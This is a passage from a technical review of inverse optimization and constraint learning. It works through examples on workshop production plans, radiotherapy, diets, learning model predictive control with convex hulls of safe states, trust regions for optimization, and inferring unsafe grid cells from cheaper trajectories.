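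Chan and Kaw also considered a decision-maker who leaves a safety margin. Radiotherapy planners, for example, choose the strength of each beam knowing that the patient will breathe and may lie slightly out of position. A plan that allows for this can look suboptimal to a learner who ignores the uncertainty. If coefficient $a_{ij}$ may vary by up to $\alpha_{ij}$ in either direction, the worst case of the constraint is

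$$\sum_j a_{ij}x_j - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}|x_j| \ge b_i,$$

and the learner infers the sizes $\alpha_{ij}$. In the same example, the third constraint has a surplus of 8 at (−2, 6). If both of its coefficients may vary by 1, the worst case uses up 2 + 6 = 8, and the observed solution lies exactly on the boundary.

In another version, the learner knows the ranges and infers how many coefficients the decision-maker expected to vary at once. If the ranges for the third constraint are 2 and 1, the possible losses at (−2, 6) are 4 and 6. With a budget of one and a half coefficients, the total loss is all of the 6 plus half of the 4, which is again 8. Finding these budgets can require solving one extra problem per constraint, so each model requires solving at most $2m$ convex problems.

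Chan and Kaw test only small two-dimensional examples like these and use radiotherapy just as motivation. In these examples, one observation determines little about the constraints or the cost. Either a tilted first constraint with a cost of (1.2, −0.6) or a margin on the third constraint with a cost of (−1, −2) explains the solution (−2, 6). Chan and Kaw acknowledge that the inferred cost may be unreasonable for the application.

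### Which regions fit when the cost is known

In *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) assume that the learner knows the cost and has many observations. They argue that if both the cost and the constraints are unknown, the learner can fit the data with a region that makes the observed solution optimal for some arbitrary objective, but that such a region has little practical use.

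Suppose we know that paint and varnish are equally profitable, so the workshop maximizes $x_1 + x_2$, but we know nothing about its machines. The records show that (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) are feasible and that (2, 2) is optimal. Let $X$ be the unknown feasible region. Assume that $X$ is convex, so that it contains every straight segment between two of its points, and that it contains no negative quantities. Write $H$ for the convex hull of the four observations, and $C$ for the triangle of non-negative plans with $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$. Then $X$ is consistent with the records exactly when

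$$H \subseteq X \subseteq C.$$

A consistent region is convex and contains the four observations, so it contains all their weighted averages and therefore $H$. It can't contain a plan outside $C$, because that plan would make more than four tonnes and (2, 2) would not be optimal. Conversely, any convex region between $H$ and $C$ allows all four observations and contains nothing better than (2, 2). Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove the result for regions with flat sides in any number of dimensions, where $C$ is also limited by all the constraints the learner already knows.

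The three regions follow from this. Both $H$ and $C$ are consistent regions, so no plan outside $H$ is guaranteed safe and no plan inside $C$ is guaranteed unsafe.

| Plans | Status | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the polygon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2), (0, 3) | Guaranteed safe | 6 |
| Outside the polygon, with a total of at most 4 | Ambiguous | 2 |
| Total above 4 | Guaranteed unsafe | Unbounded |

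The plan (2.8, 0.9) is ambiguous. It lies just outside the polygon's edge from (3, 0) to (2, 2), so the polygon, which is a consistent region, forbids it. But the plan's total is 3.7, which doesn't beat the optimum, so we can stretch the polygon to include the plan and still have a consistent region.

Knowing that the workshop has just two machines, each with a linear limit, wouldn't remove the ambiguity. One limit could be $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$, and the other could be any linear limit that permits all four observations. For every plan outside the polygon, at least one such limit rules it out.

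Inferring the polygon requires only safe observations and a convex region, but inferring the limit of 4 also requires (2, 2) to be optimal. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh treat the best recorded observation as optimal, even if no one has shown that it is. If the workshop's records had included only (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), their method would have forbidden every total above 3, including the feasible plan (2, 2).

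### From many regions to one

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's aim is to return one list of constraints, which they call an imputed feasible set. In their notation, the decision-maker minimizes $c \cdot x$ subject to unknown constraints $Ax \ge b$ and known constraints $Gx \ge h$. Given observations $x^k$, the best of which is $x^0$, they look for $A$, $b$ and non-negative weights $y$ and $w$ such that

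$$Ax^k \ge b \text{ for every } k, \qquad c\cdot x^0 = b\cdot y + h\cdot w, \qquad A^\top y + G^\top w = c.$$

They also require each row of $A$ to have length 1, which rules out empty constraints. The first condition makes every observation feasible, and the other two make $x^0$ optimal. The last two multiply unknowns together, as in Chan and Kaw's problem, but they are unnecessary because the feasible set lies between $H$ and $C$. If the learner adds $c \cdot x \ge c \cdot x^0$ to the known constraints, $x^0$ is optimal, and the learner can then add any constraints that allow all the observations.

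On a test with 19 observations and six unknown constraints, a general-purpose nonlinear solver failed to find the best answer to most versions of the original problem, and only the reformulated problem was solvable. The condition on row length still causes some difficulty, so in their experiments Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh mostly required the coefficients of each constraint to add up to 1 or −1 instead. This makes the problem easier to solve, but it excludes constraints such as $x_1 \ge x_2$, whose coefficients add up to zero.

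Infinitely many regions satisfy the conditions, so the result depends on the loss function used to score them. If the learner has a prior estimate of the constraints, the usual loss measures the distance from it. If that estimate already fits the data, the method returns it unchanged, however loose it is. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh compared several alternative loss functions on five observations: the four corners and the centre of a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). The objective was again to maximize $x_1 + x_2$, the only known constraint was $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and the learner had to supply four more.

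| What the loss favours | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | The largest consistent region, an endless strip with totals from 1 to 4 |
| A small total distance between constraints and observations | Four copies of the line through (1, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Similar total distances for all observations | Four different constraints and a much tighter region |
| At least one constraint close to each observation | Constraints through pairs of observations, two of them identical |
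| Similar distances first, then small ones | The square itself, which is the hull |

Every row uses the same observations, but the inferred regions range from the smallest consistent one to the largest. A plan such as (10, −7) is feasible in the first row and infeasible in the last only because the two rows use different losses.

Researchers choose one region for practical reasons. A planner's software needs a definite list of constraints, and in many dimensions the hull of a few observations can have an enormous number of sides and cover very little of the true region. The choice also doesn't affect the optimum while the objective stays the same, because (2, 2) is optimal in every consistent region, but it starts to matter when the objective changes. If paint became three times as profitable as varnish, a planner using the polygon would choose (3, 0), which the workshop has made before,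 while one using the largest region would choose (4, 0), which needs eight hours on a mixer available for only six.

The harm from a wrong choice depends on whether anyone checks the result. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh suggest using the inferred region as a first filter on proposals that an expert then reviews, so a mistake wastes some of the expert's time. When a robot acts on the region directly, no expert reviews its actions first.

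They tested the method on diets, using 100 days of food intake drawn from data based on a US nutrition survey. The data covered 26 foods. Eight nutritional limits were known, and the method inferred 30 more constraints to represent the eater's tastes. When the planner maximized protein using only the nutritional limits, it recommended more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage a day. Adding the inferred constraints made the diet more varied and cut its average distance from the recorded days, measured as the total difference in servings across all foods, from 30.5 to 15.2. When the planner minimized sodium, the inferred constraints cut the distance from 19.0 to 14.5.

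These results are weaker evidence than they look. The test judged a diet's palatability only by its resemblance to the recorded days, and the losses favoured constraints that fit around those days, so a diet that obeys the constraints will tend to score well. The method also assumes that the eater would never accept more protein than on the highest-protein day on record, so the recommended diet can't exceed that day's protein. The records give no evidence that the eater was trying to maximize protein or minimize sodium.

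### Rejected solutions and curved costs

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, extended the method to use past solutions that experts have labeled as accepted or rejected. The costs and constraints can also be nonlinear, as long as the cost and the feasible region are convex.

A curved cost changes the upper limit on the region. Suppose the decision-maker minimizes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the optimum is (1, 1), with a cost of 2. The point (0, 1.5) costs more, at 2.25, so it may seem that the region could include it. But a convex region that contains both points also contains (0.8, 1.1), which lies between them and costs only 1.85. So (0, 1.5) is guaranteed unsafe even though it is worse than the optimum. In general, if $f$ is the cost and $x^0$ the optimum, every consistent region lies in the half-space

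$$\nabla f(x^0)\cdot(x - x^0) \ge 0,$$

where $\nabla f(x^0)$ is the direction in which the cost rises fastest at $x^0$. In the example, this gives $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi first wrote their model with the KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal solution satisfies, which roboticists had already applied to whole trajectories. They then showed that adding this one half-space makes those conditions unnecessary.

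Each rejected solution must break at least one constraint, but which one is unknown. The model therefore has a variable for each pair of a rejected solution and a constraint. The variable is 0 if the constraint must exclude the solution and 1 otherwise, and each rejected solution must have at least one variable equal to 0. These variables make the model a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the model needs one new constraint for each rejected solution and one more to make the preferred solution optimal.

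In the workshop, suppose an expert rejects (2.8, 0.9). The plan (3.2, 0.7) must then be unsafe as well, although its total is only 3.9. If (3.2, 0.7) were allowed, the region would include the triangle with corners (3, 0), (2, 2) and (3.2, 0.7), which contains the rejected plan. The rejection moves a little over a fifth of the ambiguous area into the guaranteed-unsafe set. It adds nothing to the guaranteed-safe set, because the polygon still fits all the data. If an expert rejected a plan inside the polygon, no convex region would fit. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi assume that the learner has already removed such contradictions.

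They choose among the remaining regions by placing the constraints as far as possible from the rejected solutions and as close as possible to the accepted ones. They tested this on radiotherapy for breast cancer, where the planner tries to give the whole target area a prescribed dose of 42.4 gray while limiting the dose to the heart and lungs. Clinics have written guidelines for these doses, but oncologists often depart from them. All accepted plans in the data met both heart limits, but only 30 to 57 per cent met each of the other six guidelines, and none met all eight.

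The method inferred ten linear constraints on 14 measurements, using a random 60 per cent of the plans. Among the remaining plans, 98.4 per cent of those that satisfied the constraints had been accepted, and 94.2 per cent of the accepted plans satisfied them. Over 50 random splits, accuracy and four related measures each averaged between 95 and 100 per cent, with the lowest average for identifying rejected plans.

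Only five of the 105 plans were real, four accepted and one rejected. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi made the other 100 by randomly changing the doses in each real plan by 20 per cent, and gave every variant the same label as its original. The training and test sets therefore contain variants of the same five plans, and every rejected example comes from one patient. No oncologist judged the variants, so some may have the wrong label. The high scores show that the method can separate these five families of plans, but they give little evidence of whether its constraints would suit another patient.

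### When the observations are inexact

When the constraints are known and the cost is unknown, recording errors are usually easy to notice. If someone records the workshop's plan as (1.9, 1.9) instead of (2, 2), neither machine appears full, and only zero profits fit the record. If they record (2.1, 2.1), the plan appears impossible. Many methods therefore accept a cost that makes the observations nearly optimal. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2018), in *Inverse optimization with noisy data*, are among the few who model the noise itself when they recover a cost.

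With unknown constraints, the same errors can go undetected because the learner can adjust the constraints to fit them. If the optimum is recorded as (1.9, 1.9), the learner lowers the limit on the total to 3.8 and rules out the true optimum. If (3, 0) is recorded as (3.2, 0), the hull grows and the learner certifies plans that overload the mixer. In both cases some convex region still fits the records, so the version space isn't empty.

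Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh suggest drawing an uncertainty set around each observation and requiring the region to contain all of it. Suppose each recorded quantity may be wrong by 0.1. The optimum could have been as high as (2.1, 2.1), so only totals above 4.2 are guaranteed unsafe. That is suitably cautious, but the same rule makes the learner treat (3.1, 0) as safe, although the workshop may never have made that much paint. To keep the guarantee, the learner must certify only plans that lie in the hull for every possible position of the true observations. The plan (2.95, 0) is then no longer certified, because the workshop may have made only 2.9 tonnes that day.

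## Convex hulls of safe states and past solutions, from 2016

In the workshop example, the polygon of past plans was guaranteed safe because the unknown region was convex. Convexity is a natural assumption for machines with linear limits, but it is usually false for a robot moving among furniture, where the average of two safe positions may lie inside a table. Engineers still build hulls from past data to make sure a controller always has a safe next move and to keep an optimizer close to decisions people have already tried.

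### When an average of safe points is safe

When the hypothesis class is all convex sets, the closure algorithm returns the convex hull of the observed safe points, which is safe if the true safe set is convex. Otherwise, some pair of safe points has an unsafe point between them, and a learner that observes both will certify the unsafe point as safe.

Suppose a robot crosses a room from (0, 0) to (10, 0), in metres, with a round pillar of radius 1 metre centred at (5, 0). One demonstration passes the pillar at (5, 1.5) and another at (5, −1.5). The midpoint of these two safe positions is the centre of the pillar, so the convex hull of the safe positions includes unsafe ones. A single demonstration would cause the same error, because the straight line between the safe start and goal runs through the pillar. This error cannot be detected from the safe demonstrations alone.

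One remedy is to divide the room into convex pieces that avoid the pillar, such as the areas in front of it, behind it and on either side, and take a separate hull in each. The pieces must overlap so that the robot can pass between them, and whoever draws them must know roughly where the pillar is.

Another option is to average different quantities. If the learner describes each position by its distance and bearing from the pillar's centre, the two passing points are 1.5 metres away at bearings of 90° and −90°. Their average is 1.5 metres away at 0°, which is safe. The rule "stay at least 1 metre away" is convex in these coordinates, but the learner has to know the pillar's centre to use them. A method from 2023 averages whole policies through their feature expectations.

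A learner can also build hulls from only nearby points. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) describes an optimizer that fits a local model of an unknown constraint and confines its next trial to the hull of the points used for that model. Local hulls reduce the error but do not eliminate it. If two safe positions touch the pillar 20 centimetres apart, their midpoint is about 5 millimetres inside the pillar, compared with 13 centimetres if they are 1 metre apart.

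### States with a way out

A moving system can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Suppose a cart has position $p$ and speed $v$, both of which must stay between −4 and 4. At each step its position increases by $v$, and its speed changes by an input $u$ between −1 and 1. At position 3 and speed 2 the cart is within its limits, but its next position will be 5 whatever the input. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is why controllers look for a control-invariant subset of the safe set. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the system in the set at the next step, so the system can stay there forever.

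A model predictive controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, so a plan that looks safe may end in a state from which the system can't avoid violating a constraint later. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, solved this problem for tasks that a system repeats from the same starting state. Their controller stores every state from every run that obeyed the constraints and reached the goal, a collection they call the sampled safe set. From any state in the set, the controller can reach the goal safely by replaying the inputs that followed it.

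The controller requires every plan to end at one of these stored states, and adds the lowest recorded cost of finishing from that state to the plan's cost. After it carries out the first step, it can keep the rest of the plan and append the next recorded input, so it always has a safe plan, though it may find a better one. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that no run has a higher cost than the one before. The proof assumes an exact model of the system, no disturbances and one successful run to begin with. For a racing car, they suggest that the first run could be a very slow lap.

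### Why the hull is control invariant

Choosing among stored points makes each plan a mixed-integer problem, which is slow to solve. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, replaced the points with their convex hull. They considered linear systems, whose next state is $Ax + Bu$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, with convex limits on the state $x$ and input $u$. Let $x_i$ be the stored states, $u_i$ the input recorded at each one and $x_i^+$ the state that followed. The proof that the hull is control invariant takes four steps:

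1. Any state in the hull is an average, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It obeys the state limits because they are convex.
2. Apply the same weights to the recorded inputs, $\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$. This input is permitted because the input limits are convex.
3. Because the system is linear, the next state is
$$Ax + B\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i (Ax_i + Bu_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i^+.$$
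4. Every $x_i^+$ is itself a stored state, so the next state is in the hull, and the argument repeats.

Suppose a successful run took the cart from $(p, v) = (-2, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ and then to rest at $(0, 0)$, with inputs 0 and −1. No recorded run includes the state $(-1.5, 1)$, which is halfway between the first two states. From there, the average input, −0.5, takes the cart to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the second and third states. One more averaged step brings it to rest at the goal.

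Step 3 fails for a car that steers. Suppose the car moves 2 metres per step and has been driven from the same spot at headings of 60° and −60°. Each move takes it 1 metre forward and 1.73 metres sideways, in opposite directions, so the average result is 1 metre straight ahead. But the average heading, 0°, takes it 2 metres ahead.

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the hull on the cart, starting at position −3.95 and speed −0.05 and planning four steps ahead. The cost was the sum of the squares of the position, speed and input at every step. The first run had a cost of 57.20 and the next 49.93. After eight repetitions the cost settled at 49.92, which matched the exact optimum. The first repetition gave 99.8 per cent of the improvement. The calculation took 40 seconds, compared with two hours for the version that uses separate points.

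They conclude that the controller found the optimum in all their tests, but their results for the shortest horizon are a little weaker. When the controller planned only two steps ahead from the same start, it needed 44 repetitions, and its final cost still differed from the optimum by 0.13 per cent. From position −4 at rest, the difference was 0.42 per cent after 74 repetitions.

For a car that had to steer around an elliptical obstacle, Rosolia and Borrelli kept the separate points instead of taking their convex hull. The car's first successful run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. Even without the steering problem, the hull would have been unsafe because it would have contained the straight line from start to goal, including any part covered by the obstacle.

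In all these experiments the controller knew the constraints. It used the recorded runs to find states from which it could continue safely, and its plans could pass through new states before ending in the hull. If the constraints were unknown but convex, the same proof would still show that a controller is safe if it keeps every planned pair of state and input inside the hull of the recorded pairs. This controller would have much less room to improve, because it could never try anything outside that hull.

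### Disturbances and unknown dynamics

If wind or friction can disturb the cart, a recorded run shows only one of the states that could have followed each input. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) and *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) therefore take the hull of all the states the system could have reached under its control policy. Averaging still works because the system is linear. The sample-based method approximates these sets from past runs, so its hull may leave out possible outcomes that no run produced.

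More recent work builds invariant sets from data when the dynamics are unknown and nonlinear. *Data-Driven Motion Planning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2025) computes several ellipsoids, each with its own feedback rule that keeps the system inside, and proves that their convex hull is also invariant. A planner then moves from one ellipsoid to the next toward the goal. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) divides the safe set into cells and bounds the effect of the nonlinearity separately in each, so it can certify larger sets than it could with a single bound. Both methods start from known limits on the state and use data to learn how the system moves, so they would need another way to learn an unknown constraint.

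### Keeping an optimizer near its data

An optimizer can use a hull even when it also has a model of the constraint. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, fit a machine-learning model to past decisions and their outcomes, then search for the cheapest decision whose predicted outcome is acceptable. The search tends to end at extreme decisions, far from the data, where the predictions are least reliable. They therefore restrict each decision $x$ to a trust region, the hull of the past decisions $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_N$:

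$$x = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i \hat x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

This needs one extra variable per past decision but doesn't require computing the hull's sides. For large datasets, Maragno and colleagues start with a few points and add others only if those points could improve the solution.

They tested the method on a simplified version of a World Food Programme problem, planning food aid for Syria. The optimizer chose amounts of 25 foods to minimize cost while meeting nutritional needs and keeping predicted palatability at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data were 121,589 simulated baskets. The table compares predicted with true palatability for the optimizer's choices under 100 different sets of costs.

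| Model | Mean squared error, no hull | With hull | Seconds to solve, no hull | With hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.256 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 1.8 |
| Support vector machine | 0.226 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree | 0.273 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 7.5 |
| Random forest | 0.252 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.51 | 60 |
| Neural network | 0.055 | 0.001 | 15 | 28 |

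Without the hull, the gradient-boosting model was typically wrong by about 0.5, half the scale, although its mean squared error on ordinary baskets was only 0.006. The hull cut the typical error to about 0.13 but increased computation time from half a second to a minute.

The hull in this test marks where the predictions are credible. It isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the data include unpalatable baskets, so the model has to enforce the palatability limit. The hull of the palatable baskets alone would have been safe, because the simulator scores a basket by its distance from ideal amounts of five food groups, which makes the set of acceptable baskets convex. With real tastes that set may not be convex, since someone who likes either of two dishes may dislike a mixture of them.

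To exclude gaps in the data, Maragno and colleagues also split the baskets into clusters and allowed only decisions inside one cluster's hull. Solving 50 clusters in parallel made the computation 89 per cent faster and raised the average cost of the baskets by less than 0.25 per cent compared with the undivided hull. Restricting decisions to the undivided hull in the first place may add more to the cost. In a simpler version of the problem, they allowed decisions slightly outside the hull. The cost fell steadily as the margin grew from 0 to 0.8, while true palatability stayed near the limit of 0.5 for margins below 0.25.

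In a second test, an optimizer chose chemotherapy for groups of patients with advanced stomach cancer, based on past clinical trials. For each drug, a variable is 1 if the treatment includes it and 0 if not. Because these variables must be 0 or 1, the hull allows averages only between trials that used the same drugs, so it splits into convex pieces without any clustering. The chosen treatments raised predicted average survival from 10.9 to 12.1 months and the share of groups within the overall toxicity limit from 85 to 94 per cent. No patient received these treatments, so the figures come from other models fitted to the trial data. They exclude any group for which the optimizer found no acceptable treatment inside the hull.

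Other trust regions follow the data more closely. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022) uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that identifies outliers. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, keep the hull but attach each recorded outcome to its decision before averaging. If the only two recorded baskets scored 0.3 and 0.5, a model might predict 0.9 for the basket halfway between them. The ordinary hull would allow this prediction, but the extended hull would not, because the two scores average 0.4. In their tests on problems with known answers, the extended hull generally gave smaller prediction errors than the earlier trust regions and took little longer than the ordinary hull.

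### How the hull grows with data and dimension

Even when the safe set is convex, the hull may cover very little of it. Suppose the safe set is a box in $n$ dimensions and the learner records $N$ independent points spread evenly through it. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) gives a result by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, who found a sharp threshold at $\kappa^n$ points, where

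$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi}{e^{\gamma + 1/2}} \approx 2.14$$

and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected share of the box inside the hull approaches 0 as $n$ grows if $N \le (\kappa - \varepsilon)^n$, and approaches 1 if $N \ge (\kappa + \varepsilon)^n$. A box has $2^n$ corners, and the hull misses the space near any corner where nobody has recorded a point.

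The threshold is about 2,000 points in 10 dimensions and 180 million in 25. These figures are rough, because the threshold is exact only in the limit. A learner that knew the safe set was a box would need far fewer points, because the number needed to learn a box by taking the smallest one that encloses the examples grows only in proportion to the dimension.

Other shapes can require a larger number. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that the required number grows at least exponentially for a broad family of distributions on convex sets. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) shows that it grows faster than any exponential for a ball, which curves everywhere.

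The 121,589 food baskets number only about 1/1,500 of the threshold for a 25-dimensional box. They probably cover more than that comparison suggests, because Maragno and colleagues generated them by solving diet problems with many different costs. Optimal solutions tend to lie at the edges and corners of the permitted region, where a single point enlarges the hull most. For the same reason, optimal demonstrations tend to enlarge the hull more than cautious ones do.

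In datasets with about 100 dimensions or more, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of earlier ones. Zhu and Burer cite this finding as a reason to enlarge the hull. However, an enlarged hull is not guaranteed to contain only safe points, because if a recorded point lies on the true boundary, any margin around it includes unsafe points.

A small hull matters less when the task never changes. The cart's controller reached the optimum with a few runs because every run had the same start and goal, and each plan only had to end in the hull. If a new start were too far away for the cart to reach the hull within the planning horizon, the controller would have no plan.

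## Unsafe trajectories inferred from cheaper alternatives, 2018

A convex hull of safe states can't show that any state is forbidden, and it fails when an obstacle stands in the middle of a room. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method can handle obstacles of any shape, and it learns about them from safe demonstrations. The learner generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrations, concludes that each one breaks the unknown constraint, and works out which grid cells must be unsafe.

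The learner knows everything about each task except the unknown constraint, and it can combine evidence from tasks with different costs, starts and goals.

### Why a cheaper trajectory must be unsafe

Let $\xi^*$ be an optimal demonstration and $K$ the set of trajectories that obey every known constraint, including the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal. The cheaper trajectories are

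$$T(\xi^*) = \{\xi \in K : c(\xi) < c(\xi^*)\}.$$

If one of them were safe, the demonstration would not be optimal, so every trajectory in $T(\xi^*)$ is unsafe.

The argument holds only if the demonstration is globally optimal, meaning that it beats every permitted trajectory, not just similar ones. If a driver takes the best route around the left of a building when the right side is shorter, the learner will wrongly conclude that the right side is forbidden. Chou and colleagues later described the need for global optimality and a known cost as drawbacks of this approach, and in 2020 they published a method for demonstrations that are only locally optimal.

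Suppose a robot must go from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps of at most 1.5 metres each, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. A round pillar of radius 1 metre stands at (0, 0), and the robot may touch its surface but not enter it. The demonstrator stops halfway at (0, 1), for a cost of 4. A stop at $(x, y)$ would have cost $2x^2 + 2y^2 + 2$, which is less than 4 whenever $x^2 + y^2 < 1$. The start and goal are known to be safe, so a learner that has never seen the pillar can conclude that every point inside this circle and within 1.5 metres of both ends is unsafe. These points cover almost half of the pillar.

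The straight lines between the robot's stops cut through the pillar. This discrete-time model allows that because it checks only the stops. Some demonstrations in Chou and colleagues' experiments also cross obstacles between recorded positions.

The cheaper trajectories in this example form a simple two-dimensional region. But a trajectory with 50 free positions in the plane has 100 dimensions, so the learner can't list all the cheaper alternatives. Chou and colleagues say that finding them is the hardest part of the problem, because it amounts to planning a new trajectory each time.

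### Hit-and-run sampling

They find cheaper trajectories with hit-and-run sampling, a random walk that stays inside a given set:

1. Start from the demonstration.
2. Choose a random direction in the space of trajectories. Moving in that direction changes all the states and controls together, in fixed proportions.
3. Find where the line through the current trajectory in that direction enters and leaves the set of cheaper trajectories.
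4. Choose a point at random between those two ends, and record it as an unsafe trajectory.
5. Repeat from the new trajectory.

In the pillar example, suppose the first random direction is (−0.6, −0.8). Moving the stop a distance $\beta$ from (0, 1) in that direction puts it at a squared distance of $\beta^2 - 1.6\beta + 1$ from the pillar's centre, which is below 1 when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.6. If the learner draws $\beta = 0.5$, the new stop is (−0.3, 0.6) and the trip costs 2.9, so that point is unsafe. If it draws $\beta = 1.2$, the stop is (−0.72, 0.04). The second step would be 1.72 metres, which is longer than the robot can take, so the learner discards the sample.

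How the learner finds the two ends of the line depends on the system. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the cheaper trajectories form an ellipsoid, and the ends are the two solutions of a quadratic equation, as in the pillar example. The difficulty is that a random direction usually produces states that don't follow from the controls. Chou and colleagues correct this with a matrix $D$ that replaces each state with the one that the previous state and control would produce. The first multiplication by $D$ corrects the second state, the next corrects the third, and after $T-1$ multiplications all $T$ states are consistent, just as if the learner had simulated the controls from the start. If the cost of a trajectory is $\xi^\top V \xi$ for some matrix $V$, the ellipsoid is

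$$\xi^\top (D^{T-1})^\top V D^{T-1}\, \xi < c(\xi^*).$$

To make the samples reach the goal, they add a penalty to the cost, up to $10^{10}$ times the squared distance between the final state and the goal. This doesn't change the demonstration's cost, because the demonstration ends at the goal. They reject samples that exceed the control limits.

If the cost is convex but not quadratic, such as the sum of step lengths instead of squared step lengths, the line still crosses the set in a single segment. The learner then finds the segment's ends numerically.

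In all other cases, including any system with nonlinear dynamics, such as a car, the line may leave the set and enter it again. The learner starts with a range of possible step sizes, say −2 to 2, and draws one at random. If a step of 1.3 gives a trajectory that isn't cheaper or breaks a known constraint, the learner shortens the range to −2 to 1.3 and draws again. It stops when it finds a valid trajectory or the range becomes too small. To help the walk spread, Chou and colleagues let it pass through trajectories that miss the goal by up to 0.01, but they keep only those that end within 0.001 of it.

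In *Hit-and-Run for Sampling and Planning in Non-Convex Spaces*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Gabillon and colleagues (2016) explain that the walk eventually samples the whole set evenly. For convex sets, the number of steps this takes was already known to grow only polynomially with the dimension $n$. They prove a similar result for non-convex sets that meet certain smoothness conditions, with a bound proportional to $n^6$. In 100 dimensions, $n^6$ is a trillion, while Chou and colleagues drew 10,000 trajectories in each of their nonlinear experiments. The walk may spread much faster than the bound suggests, but nothing guarantees that Chou and colleagues' samples were close to even.

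Uneven sampling may cause the learner to miss the most informative alternatives, but the inference is still valid because a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe however the learner found it. The learner is most likely to miss these alternatives when the dynamics leave little freedom, because the set of lower-cost trajectories is then thin and the walk can take only tiny steps.

### From unsafe trajectories to unsafe cells

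The learner now has trajectories that are safe everywhere and others that are unsafe somewhere. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells $z_1, \dots, z_G$ and give each cell a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data impose two conditions:

$$\sum_{z \text{ on a demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \text{ on a cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every cheaper trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell. Finding cell values that satisfy both conditions is an integer program, and the version space contains every assignment that satisfies them.

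There can be up to $2^G$ such assignments, so the learner tests each cell for a contradiction instead of listing them all. It sets the cell to safe, and if a solver finds no assignment that fits the data, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This takes at most $G$ solver calls, which can run in parallel, and the learner can skip any cell that a demonstration visited.

Suppose a demonstration visits cell 4, and one cheaper trajectory passes through cells 4 and 5. Cell 4 is safe, so cell 5 must be unsafe. If another cheaper trajectory passes through cells 5 and 6, the learner can't conclude anything about cell 6, because cell 5 is enough to make that trajectory unsafe.

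A cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some lower-cost trajectory passes through it and visits no other unexplored cell. If every lower-cost trajectory through the cell also visits another unexplored one, the data are consistent with this cell being safe and all the others being unsafe. For example, if 10,000 lower-cost trajectories all pass through the same two unexplored cells, the learner still cannot tell which of the two is unsafe.

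Treating cells as independent also limits what the learner can certify as safe. Marking an unexplored cell unsafe never violates either condition, so the guaranteed-safe set contains only the cells that demonstrations visited. A learner that assumes a shape for the constraint, such as a box, can extrapolate further.

If a user needs a single obstacle map, Chou and colleagues use a prior to choose among the consistent assignments. In their experiments, the prior penalizes differences between neighbouring cells, which favours solid, smooth obstacles. The resulting map fits the data but is not guaranteed to be correct.

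### Why short sub-trajectories are more informative

Suppose an unsafe trajectory visits five of 25 cells, and the first and last of the five are known to be safe. The learner can rule out only the hypotheses that make all three middle cells safe. These make up $2^{22}$ of the $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, so the trajectory eliminates at most one eighth of the possible sets. If only one cell on the trajectory were in doubt, that cell would have to be unsafe, which would eliminate half.

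Chou and colleagues therefore vary only a short stretch of the demonstration. If they move just one state, the new state is the only one that can be unsafe. The pillar example works this way because the start and goal are fixed and only the stop can move.

Sampling the short stretch by itself is faster than sampling whole trajectories with most of their states fixed. This works only if lowering the cost of one stretch always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as it does when the total cost is a sum over time steps. It doesn't work if the cost is, say, the highest acceleration at any point in the trajectory. If the hardest braking came at the end, a smoother turn halfway along wouldn't lower that cost, so the altered trajectory might be safe.

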